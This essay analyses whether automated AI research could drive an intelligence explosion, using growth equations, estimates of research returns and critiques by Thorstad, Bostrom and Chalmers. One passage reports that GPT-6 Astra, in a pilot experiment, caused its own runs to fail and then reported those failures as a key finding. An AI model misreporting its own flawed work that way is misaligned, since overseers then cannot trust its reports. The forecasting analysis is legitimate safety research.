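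Forecasts that intelligence will grow a thousandfold, or faster than exponentially, depend on the scale used to measure it. Whether growth reaches infinity depends much less on the scale, but hardly anyone expects a real infinity. Ord acknowledges that his categories rely on growth that continues forever. He hopes they will still be natural ones for growth that stops, but admits that nothing guarantees it.

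Some claims about the speed of AI progress don't depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord imagines AI that makes AI research ten times faster, so that each year brings the progress people alone would have made in a decade. The system people would have built in year 10 then arrives in year 1, whether progress is measured in Elo points, odds or any other unit. A forecaster can therefore make a definite claim about how many years of ordinary progress will fit into one year without putting a number on intelligence.

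### When infinity is only 100 per cent

Two measures of the same progress can behave very differently if one has a ceiling and the other doesn't. Ord uses the example of mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs, on average, before it makes a mistake. Suppose that an AI does tasks lasting an hour each and gets 10 per cent of them wrong, and that its error rate falls by one percentage point a month. At first it fails once every ten hours on average. After five months it fails once every 20 hours, and after nine months once every 100 hours. After ten months it makes no mistakes, so the mean time between failures is infinite. The mean time between failures has grown hyperbolically, as in models of an intelligence explosion, while accuracy has only risen at a steady rate from 90 to 100 per cent.

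Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe such cases. When Karl Schwarzschild published the first mathematical description of a black hole in 1916, his equations gave infinities at both the centre and the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the horizon was a coordinate singularity, which comes from the way of measuring and disappears when one measures differently. The North Pole is a more familiar example, since every line of longitude meets there but the place itself is ordinary. The AI that stops making mistakes has also reached a coordinate singularity. The infinity at the centre of a black hole, by contrast, is an essential singularity, which no change of coordinates removes.

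The distinction is harder to apply to minds than to black holes. Physicists can calculate the curvature of spacetime in a way that doesn't depend on the coordinates, and it is finite at the horizon and infinite at the centre. Nobody has an equivalent measure for intelligence. Anyone can convert an endlessly rising score into one with a ceiling, just as the share of games won has a ceiling while the Elo rating doesn't. So a finite measure can show that a singularity is unreal only if it doesn't leave out differences that matter. The measure in the example of the AI's errors meets this condition, since no AI can do better than making no mistakes on those tasks. The share of chess games won against one person doesn't, because two programs that always beat that person may still differ greatly in strength.

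Ord's warning applies to one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon: the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes about half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially, or perhaps faster. But they behave somewhat like a mean time between failures. If a model has the same chance of failing in every hour of work, halving that chance doubles its time horizon, and removing it makes the horizon infinite. A model with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's benchmark, mostly routine professional work on a computer, with perfect reliability and at any length. It might still be worse than people at learning on the job, learning from few examples or having original ideas, and other systems could solve much harder problems with much less computing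 power. A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily make a model faster, so it might not shorten the time needed to build the next one.

The benchmark also has no tasks longer than 16 hours, and METR warns against using the current version to estimate longer horizons.

### A universal measure

The best case for a single scale comes from formal theory. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

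Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent and μ is an environment, meaning a task with a rule for giving rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, and simpler environments get more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

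The formula gives every agent a score, so any two agents can be compared. It doesn't refer to people or single out any skill. Anyone who thinks a single scale of intelligence is incoherent has to explain what is wrong with this one.

However, this measure does not give the singularity's defenders a quantity that could explode without limit. The weights add up to no more than 1 and no reward is greater than 1, so no agent can score above 1. An agent that scored 0.01 could never become a thousand times more intelligent on this scale. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, describe intelligence as a continuum that ends with AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but increasingly powerful systems could approach it. The limit offers little reassurance to people worried about superintelligence. Most things people care about, such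 as running a company or curing a disease, would take very long programs to simulate and so have tiny weights, which means that a change in the score too small to notice could correspond to an enormous change in the world.

The formula is also hard to use. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that building a practical test from it is not straightforward, because the score is "only asymptotically computable". More computing brings an estimate closer to the true value, but there is no general way to know how close. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length, so changing the language changes which tasks count as simple, and possibly which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simplicity with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.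 *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on performance across many environments but rejects this justification.

Genewein and colleagues don't use the score literally. They suggest that it could be restricted to tasks that interest people now or will in the future, although a strict restriction would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI. They also note that AIXI is a method of learning, so it should be compared with the process of building and training a language model rather than with the finished model. With ideal algorithms, the universal score would rise smoothly as computing power increased, but they warn that real systems may have "jagged" abilities, far above the human level at some tasks and far below it at others.

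### Uneven abilities

Tests from late 2026 show how uneven these abilities can be. *GestaltBench* (2026) compared seven people with AI models on 12 kinds of visual puzzle that require combining small cues into a whole picture. People averaged 66 per cent overall and at least 37 per cent on every kind, while every model scored below 10 per cent on at least six kinds. On one kind, however, the best model scored 88 per cent and people averaged 71; on another, the best model scored 18 per cent and people averaged 89. Seven people is a small sample, and the gaps may already be smaller because the models tested included GPT-5.5, which is well behind the current best. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a broader test with 2,876 image questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in the models it tested.

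People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a single number describes human abilities fairly well. A single number describes current AI less well, even when it combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of its employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the models met that standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index.

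A model's score on such tasks doesn't show how close it is to replacing a person. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that in an earlier round the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees' work. They caution that this doesn't mean AI is 65 per cent of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. A person who handed in any of the same results would have had to revise them or start again. However, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

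The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. This difference matters for Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity because AI research involves both. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too little text to work with, and 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. An AI that makes this kind of mistake can speed up research by writing code, but people still have to check how it interprets its experiments.

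## When does a growth model really reach infinity?

Suppose that researchers agree on a number for AI capability, such as computational efficiency, and call it A. Most models of an intelligence explosion then link the speed of progress to the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here dA/dt is A's yearly rate of increase at a given moment, k is a constant, and the exponent p measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. If p is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate stays the same and A grows exponentially. If p is 2, doubling A quadruples the yearly gain.

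### The date of the infinity

When p is above 1, each doubling of A multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^(p−1), so the next doubling is shorter by the same factor. The doubling times form a geometric series with a finite sum, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

To find the date exactly, note that a small gain dA takes a time of dA/(kA^p). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to some higher level A gives

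t = [1/A₀^(p−1) − 1/A^(p−1)] / [k(p−1)]

As A gets larger, 1/A^(p−1) shrinks towards zero, so the time needed to pass every finite level is

t* = 1 / [k(p−1)A₀^(p−1)]

With A₀ = 1, k = 0.1 and p = 2, t* is ten years, which is when the earlier example of hyperbolic growth became infinite. With p = 1, the same addition gives t = ln(A/A₀)/k, which increases without limit as A grows, so A never becomes infinite. A also never becomes infinite for any p below 1.

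If capability always rises at least as fast as kA^p, with p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than t*, even if the equation doesn't hold exactly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses this fact.

A small change in p can determine whether A ever reaches infinity, yet make little difference to A for a long time. With A₀ still at 1 and k at 0.1, A reaches infinity after a thousand years if p = 1.01, but never does if p = 1. After fifty years, A is about 169 in the first case and 148 in the second.

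Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives the example dA/dt = A ln A. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, but only as fast as ln A, so A grows as a double exponential. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with ln A because they learned a little from one another. Kurzweil thought this form more plausible than one with p above 1, since he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

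### Where the exponent comes from

Recent models of AI research derive p from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to parallel effort. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double the pace of progress, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed research staff adds the same amount to A every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

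Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model. Research produces growth, but with a fixed number of researchers the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Dividing both sides of the equation by A shows that this rate is proportional to L^λ/A^β. To keep the rate constant while A doubles, L^λ has to rise by a factor of 2^β, which takes β/λ doublings of the workforce. Each doubling of the workforce therefore sustains λ/β doublings of A. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. In Jones's model, technology grows exponentially because the population and the number of researchers grow exponentially.

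Full automation changes where the researchers come from. As GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* explains, companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, which could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on frontier AI. If A is computational efficiency, or AI work per unit of computing power, and C is the computing power available, the workforce is L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

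dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the original growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 when λ is greater than β, that is, when r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of A now doubles the workforce, while keeping the percentage growth rate constant requires 1/r doublings of the workforce. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress speeds up.

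Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, while some other sources use r for a different quantity. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, but their values generally differ.

The result depends on computing power for experiments staying constant and research labour being proportional to the level of software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* states both simplifications. A larger workforce may not help much if it has to wait for computers to run its experiments. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats computing power as a separate input to research, and two versions of its model give different results on the same data from four AI companies.

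### A worked example

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Xiaoyu Li and three co-authors put numbers into this model. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from the GovAI working paper, so p is 1.39 and r is about 1.386. They also assume that A starts out growing at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months. This rate is ln 2/4.5, or about 15.4 per cent a month. For this model, the formula for t* reduces to one divided by the product of p − 1 and the starting growth rate:

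t* = 1 / (0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 16.65 months

Li and colleagues chose the inputs to this calculation to illustrate how the formula works, and they say repeatedly that it is not a forecast. Modest changes to the inputs move the date considerably.

Even the phrase "a doubling time of 4.5 months" is ambiguous. In the calculation above, growth speeds up during the first doubling, so it takes only 3.94 months. If the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, A reaches infinity after 19 months. If A instead starts by gaining 1/4.5 of its value per month, or 22 per cent, it reaches infinity after 11.5 months.

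The value of λ matters even more. In the standard economic model, λ is at most 1, because extra researchers get in one another's way. With a value of 1.40, doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and the model would never reach infinity. This calculation tests how sensitive the result is to λ. It doesn't correct the estimate, because fitting the model with λ fixed at 1 would probably give a different β.

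Most of the growth also comes late. In the version where the first doubling lasts 4.5 months, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before: 4.5 months, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and so on. The first nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, take 17.3 months, and the infinitely many that remain happen within the next seven weeks.

### Infinitely many rounds

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so that every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. But AI developers work in rounds, and they must design, train and test each system before it can help to build its successor. Growth in steps can sometimes be treated as continuous. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, and a smooth curve describes the howl well enough, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

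If a system starts at A = 1 and grows continuously at the rate dA/dt = A², with time measured in years, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the system instead gains A² in a single step each year, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. These numbers grow extremely fast, but A stays finite after every step, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

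The only way to reach infinity by a finite date is to fit infinitely many rounds in before it. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and Aₙ the capability after it. His theorem states that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite, and Aₙ eventually passes every finite level.

Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds end before any given date. If Aₙ stays below some ceiling, it can't reach infinity even after infinitely many rounds. Together the conditions are sufficient, because all the rounds are over by the date ΣTₙ, and by then Aₙ has passed every finite level. Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps.

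Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, although it takes about 12,000 generations to reach ten years. If the first generation takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the last, the total is two years.

If rounds of improvement shorten too slowly, growth never reaches infinity, however much progress each round makes. Suppose that the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast but stays finite at every date, because the lengths of the rounds add up to an infinite time. Now suppose that the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A grows by less each round, yet it becomes infinite after about a hundred years, because infinitely many rounds fit into that time.

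### Solomonoff's doublings

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, described a simple case in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. Suppose AI takes over designing them. After the first doubling, the AI designers run twice as fast and need only one year for the next. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on, so the model goes through infinitely many doublings in four years.

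Both of Ord's conditions hold, so Solomonoff's model still reaches infinity when growth happens in rounds rather than continuously, but not if each round has a minimum length. The table compares the model with a version in which every round takes at least a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips.

| Round | Speed after the round | Ends at month, no minimum | Ends at month, one-month minimum |
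|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 7 | 128 | 47.63 | 48.5 |
| 18 | 262,144 | just under 48 | 59.5 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | 48 | never |

The two versions are identical for five rounds. After that, computer speed in the version with a minimum doubles once a month, which is ordinary exponential growth. At month 48, when Solomonoff's computers become infinitely fast, those with the minimum are 64 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then increases more than 4,000-fold every year, so growth is still fast without the infinity.

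The growth becomes exponential because every round still doubles the speed. If each round added a fixed amount, the growth would become linear. If each round multiplied the speed by a larger factor than the last, growth would stay faster than exponential but still not reach infinity.

Generation times in AI research vary widely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and finding a better method for a model's initial training could take months, but an agent can rewrite its own scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) in seconds. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, since an agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold still has the same model inside. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* responds to worries about slow training by arguing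 that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so AI could keep speeding them up. This is a good reason to expect generation times to fall, perhaps by a lot. But growth would reach infinity only if they fell without any lower limit, and it is hard to see how a physical process could do that.

### Chance and delay

The worked example gives a single date because it leaves out chance. Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random. Each idea raises A by the same percentage, and ideas come more often, on average, as A rises. In this model A becomes infinite with certainty if r is above 1 and never does if r is 1 or less, which is the same threshold as before. But the date now has a probability distribution, and its width depends on how much each idea raises A. The next table uses the same values of λ and β and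 the same starting rate of about 15.4 per cent a month.

| Effect of one idea on A | Average date of infinity | Range containing 90% of dates | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost none |
| Raises it by 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubles it | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Raises it tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

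Good and bad luck largely cancel out when there are many small ideas, but when there are a few big ones, the date depends heavily on when the first one arrives.

As the date approaches, forecasts become more precise in calendar time but not relative to the time remaining. If each new idea doubles A and the next one is due in a month on average, the infinity is 4.2 months away on average, with a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 7.1 months. When the next idea is due in a week on average, the same figures apply in weeks. A plan that needs a year's notice therefore has to start while doublings are still slow.

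Uncertainty about r widens the range of possible dates much more than random variation does. Li and colleagues use an illustrative distribution based on one published estimate, which puts r between 0.727 and 2.094 with 90 per cent probability. The chance that r is above 1 is then about 74 per cent. If it is, the median date is 17.3 months away, with a 15 per cent chance that it is more than five years away and a 7 per cent chance that it is more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of r just above 1 put the date arbitrarily far in the future.

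A fixed delay removes the infinity. Li and colleagues suppose that an improvement joins the research workforce only after some deployment time, so today's progress depends on the AI of, say, three months ago. The workforce's abilities during any three-month period are therefore finite and already determined, so it can produce only finite progress. With r at 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so A grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity. This proof assumes that all the feedback passes through the delay, and it wouldn't apply if some improvements sped up research immediately.

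In the continuous model, permanently diverting half of the AI workforce to other work, such as safety, only postpones the infinity, from 16.65 months to about 44. To remove it, the diverted share has to keep rising with capability. A share that reaches 47 per cent when A is ten times its starting level and 85 per cent when A is a thousand times that level would be just enough to make growth exponential.

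### Why short-run data cannot settle it

Whether a growth model reaches infinity depends on how growth behaves at every future level of capability, but measurements cover only the levels already reached. In the earlier example, A starts at 1, follows dA/dt = 0.1A², and becomes infinite in year 10. Suppose a second system follows the same equation until A reaches 100, in year 9.9, and then switches to dA/dt = 10A. Both equations give the same growth rate at A = 100, so the switch causes no sudden jump. In year 10 the first system becomes infinite while the second reaches about 272, but even a perfectly precise measurement taken before the switch could not have told them apart.

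Conversely, a system might grow at a steady 10 per cent for seventy years and then switch to a rule with p = 2, which takes it to infinity a decade later. Evidence that p is above 1 over some range therefore supports a forecast of infinity, and evidence that p is below 1 counts against it, but neither is decisive without good reasons to think the same rule will continue.

Rising growth rates alone are even weaker evidence. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence, A, that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months. A is then enormous after two years but never becomes infinite, even though its early growth looks like the start of a hyperbola.

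Recent measurements of AI research are much rougher than these examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI capabilities are advancing at about twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A doubled pace could be a one-off gain that leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, a move to faster exponential growth, or an early part of a hyperbola. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the measured speed-up from the question of whether the feedback loop would keep accelerating with computing power held fixed. Superintelligence within a year would be momentous whichever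 curve led to it, so these forecasts don't depend on growth reaching infinity. But a doubled pace doesn't establish that the acceleration will compound, as Cotra's extrapolation requires.

Even an ideal observer would often detect the acceleration late. Li and colleagues imagine someone who sees every idea as it arrives and only has to decide whether ideas come at a constant average rate or speed up by a known factor each time. If every idea raises A by 1 per cent, the observer needs 130 ideas to keep the risk of error to 5 per cent. That takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months before the model reaches infinity. If every idea doubles A, the observer needs nine ideas, which take 17.3 months and leave less than two months. Real observers know neither the factor nor the exact date of each idea, and they have to consider more than two possibilities.

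Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose to estimate p from a company's records by comparing how fast capability is growing with how high it already is. Their estimate depends on how the test scores are scaled, although they say it doesn't. For example, switching an exponentially growing score to a logarithmic scale changes p from 1 to 0.

A further problem is that their own measure of capability can have an upper limit. It tracks how close an AI's errors on a set of tests are to the lowest level any system could achieve. If the errors start at twice that minimum on every test, the score can rise by at most ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever p appears to be in the meantime.

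### Where the model stops

Within a model, exact conditions determine whether a literal singularity occurs, and anyone can calculate its date. Like a physicist faced with an infinity, Ord takes it as a sign that in the real world some other process must take over before that date. According to Li and colleagues, the GovAI working paper treats "infinite progress in finite time" in the same way.

Several limits could keep growth from reaching infinity. Generation times may reach a minimum, as in the modified version of Solomonoff's example. Jafari and colleagues derive limits on the speed of improvement from electrical power, cooling, memory and how fast computers can move data. Capability itself may level off, and Ord points out that it could do so well short of the limits of intelligence, because silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data each have their own limits. He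 considers it quite plausible that growth would accelerate as machines replace people and rounds of improvement get shorter, settle into a very fast exponential when the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally flatten into an S-curve.

As with Bostrom's 18-month model, how far A rises under the formula depends on when the formula fails. In the version of the worked example where the first doubling takes 4.5 months, if the formula fails once a doubling would take less than a month, it lasts about 15 months and A rises 64-fold. If it holds until a doubling takes about a day, it lasts less than four months longer, and A rises 262,144-fold in total.

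## Is there good reason to expect AI research to accelerate itself?

The growth equation implies that progress would explode if the returns to research were high enough, but it doesn't establish that they are. Chalmers and Bostrom gave the two best-known philosophical arguments for expecting an explosion. Thorstad has argued against both, and researchers have since tried to measure the returns directly.

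### Two arguments for an explosion

Chalmers's 2010 argument relies on the proportionality thesis, his term for the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, an AI that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its predecessor can design a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. An intelligence explosion follows if the generations come quickly enough.

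The thesis has to hold for many generations. At 10 per cent a generation, a thousandfold improvement takes 73 generations. If each gain is instead only four-fifths as large as the last (10 per cent, 8 per cent, 6.4 per cent and so on), no later AI will ever be more than about 63 per cent better than the first.

Chalmers's evidence was his comparison between Turing and an average person. Apart from the doubt about what this comparison measures, Thorstad objects that it is only one data point. It comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful and no resource had run short. A sceptic can accept that gains were proportionate in Turing's time and still expect them to shrink later.

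In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom split the problem into two parts:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Bostrom supposed that people work on a system with constant effort and double its capacity every 18 months, until it can contribute substantially to its own design. He also supposed that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that a system twice as intelligent takes half as much effort to improve by one unit.

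Let I be the system's intelligence, which starts at 1, when the system contributes as much as its human designers. The model is dI/dt = k(1 + I)I, with k equal to ln 2/18 per month. Under these assumptions, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months, matching Bostrom's result. The next table changes only the assumption about recalcitrance.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Intelligence after 18 months | Time to a thousandfold rise |
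|---|---|---|
| falls in inverse proportion | infinite | just under 18 months |
| stays constant | 3 | 13.5 years |
| rises in proportion | 2.1 | about 2,150 years |

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on why recalcitrance should fall. Bostrom suggested that engineers could quickly simplify the first working emulation of a human brain, train systems on far more text, or run them on more hardware. Thorstad finds these suggestions plausible but modest, since each describes only a burst of improvement. Bostrom himself conceded that improvements to brain emulations might soon bring diminishing returns. He also suggested that one clever software insight might be enough, or that a system might at some point turn its general reasoning on itself. Thorstad replies that these suggestions describe an explosion without giving evidence that one is likely.

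Bostrom's remaining support came from Moore's law. He treated the doubling of transistor counts every 18 months as roughly the result of constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance had been falling. Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant, and that nobody has shown that intelligence rises in step with transistor counts.

### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad also gives five general reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow so fast for so long.

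He begins with the burden of proof, arguing that sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary and so needs strong evidence, not just a few suggestive considerations. The claim of a thousandfold rise needs much more evidence than the claim that five years of ordinary progress could happen in one.

Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 per cent. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold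 between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on research. AI researchers might be better than people at keeping up with a growing body of knowledge, but Thorstad argues that they too would find good ideas increasingly hard to come by.

The semiconductor figures are less damaging to the idea of an explosion than they look. Transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21.5 times, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore sustained about five doublings of transistor count, which in the growth model means that r was about 5, far above the threshold of 1. This also weakens Thorstad's reply to Bostrom. If transistors are the unit, recalcitrance is the effort needed for each extra transistor. That fell enormously, because although effort per doubling rose eighteen-fold,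 a doubling in 2014 added millions of times more transistors than one in 1971. Thorstad's important point is his other one, that intelligence may not keep pace with hardware. The drug and crop figures look much worse for an explosion, and because fields differ this much, the returns to AI research have to be measured directly rather than inferred from other fields.

Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks, an argument he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can be made arbitrarily fast but the remaining tenth can't be sped up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This rules out infinite speed, but AI research that ran ten times faster would still produce a decade of progress each year while that pace lasted.

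He also expects physical limits to slow growth. Denser chips need more power and overheat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. His last reason is that performance has risen much more slowly than computing power. He cites scaling laws as well as the results for chess and weather forecasting. Scaling laws are formulas relating a model's errors to its size, data and computing power. They are power laws, so each cut in errors takes a larger increase in resources than the one before.

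### Feedback through software alone

Manufacturing and physics limit hardware, but an AI can also improve software. In a 2025 Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Better architectures, training methods, data and scaffolds would get more out of the same chips. They expect that soon after such AI arrived, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

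Eth and Davidson accept that ideas get harder to find, and ask whether AI would improve quickly enough to make up for it. They conclude that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. On the growth model, that means r is above 1 and progress would keep speeding up. They grant that a fixed supply of computing power and months-long training runs would slow progress. They find "plausible workarounds" for both, though these could still fail.

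*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a position between theirs and Thorstad's, rejecting the most extreme takeoffs but leaving open the possibility of fast gains that matter for safety.

The growth model supports this middle position, because automation can speed up research a great deal even when r is below 1. Suppose that people double software efficiency once a year, that full automation suddenly makes progress ten times as fast, and that λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so r is 0.7. Software efficiency then doubles 5.4 times in the first year, 2.5 times in the second and 1.6 times in the third. The feedback loop is too weak to sustain the initial pace, but the first two years still bring about eight years of ordinary progress, which would be a serious problem for a safety team that had planned on having all eight.

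### How researchers estimate r

The basic way to estimate r is to divide the number of times software efficiency has doubled by the number of times research effort has doubled over the same period. If efficiency has doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r is 1.5. This works as long as both have grown at steady rates, but researchers have no direct measure of effort and only rough measures of efficiency.

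Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r using two measures of effort. With the first, the number of published papers, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models, and were highest for language models. The estimates were very uncertain, and as a whole they fell on both sides of 1.

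For the second they used OpenAI's own growth from late 2022 to 2025. Training efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year, which means that it roughly tripled annually. Spending on computing power grew at 1.3 and staff numbers at 0.85. Computing took about two-thirds of the research budget, so Ho and Whitfill gave it two-thirds of the weight. Assuming that twice the computers and twice the staff make twice the effort, the sum is:

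growth in effort = (0.67 × 1.3) + (0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 1.15

r ≈ 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This estimate of r is close enough to 1 that small errors in any of the inputs would change the conclusion. It also describes a period when computing power was growing fast. In a software-only explosion, the chips stay fixed and only labour grows, so Ho and Whitfill multiply r by labour's share, which is one third. This lowers the estimate based on the OpenAI figures to about 0.32. With this correction, all their estimates fall below 1.

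The r of about 1.39 in the earlier worked example comes from *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jakub Pachocki, published through a University of Cambridge programme. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, the working paper builds on Ho and Whitfill's estimates, so its figure is hardly independent confirmation of them.

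All these estimates share certain weaknesses. Ideas cross between fields, so counting only language papers or OpenAI's staff leaves out relevant research, such as work done at universities. For example, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses residual connections, a component that came largely from work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think leaving out outside research may make their estimates of r too low, because research outside the companies has probably grown more slowly. They also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up.

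The equation itself may fail when research effort rises very quickly. Economists designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. It sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with infinitely many researchers it predicts infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill find it implausible that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, could make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. The models also treat an improvement in AI's ability as an increase in its quantity. Yet infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably do little for research, and nobody has good data on how many ordinary researchers one brilliant researcher is worth.

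### Does computing power hold research back?

Multiplying r by a third assumes a particular relationship between labour and computing power, in which more of one always makes up for a shortage of the other, though less and less well. Economists use a more general formula to allow for other possibilities:

F = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is effective research effort, K is computing power, L is labour and a is the weight on computing. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. If ρ is below zero, a shortage of either limits how much the other can contribute. As L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero, and F can't rise above a^(1/ρ) × K.

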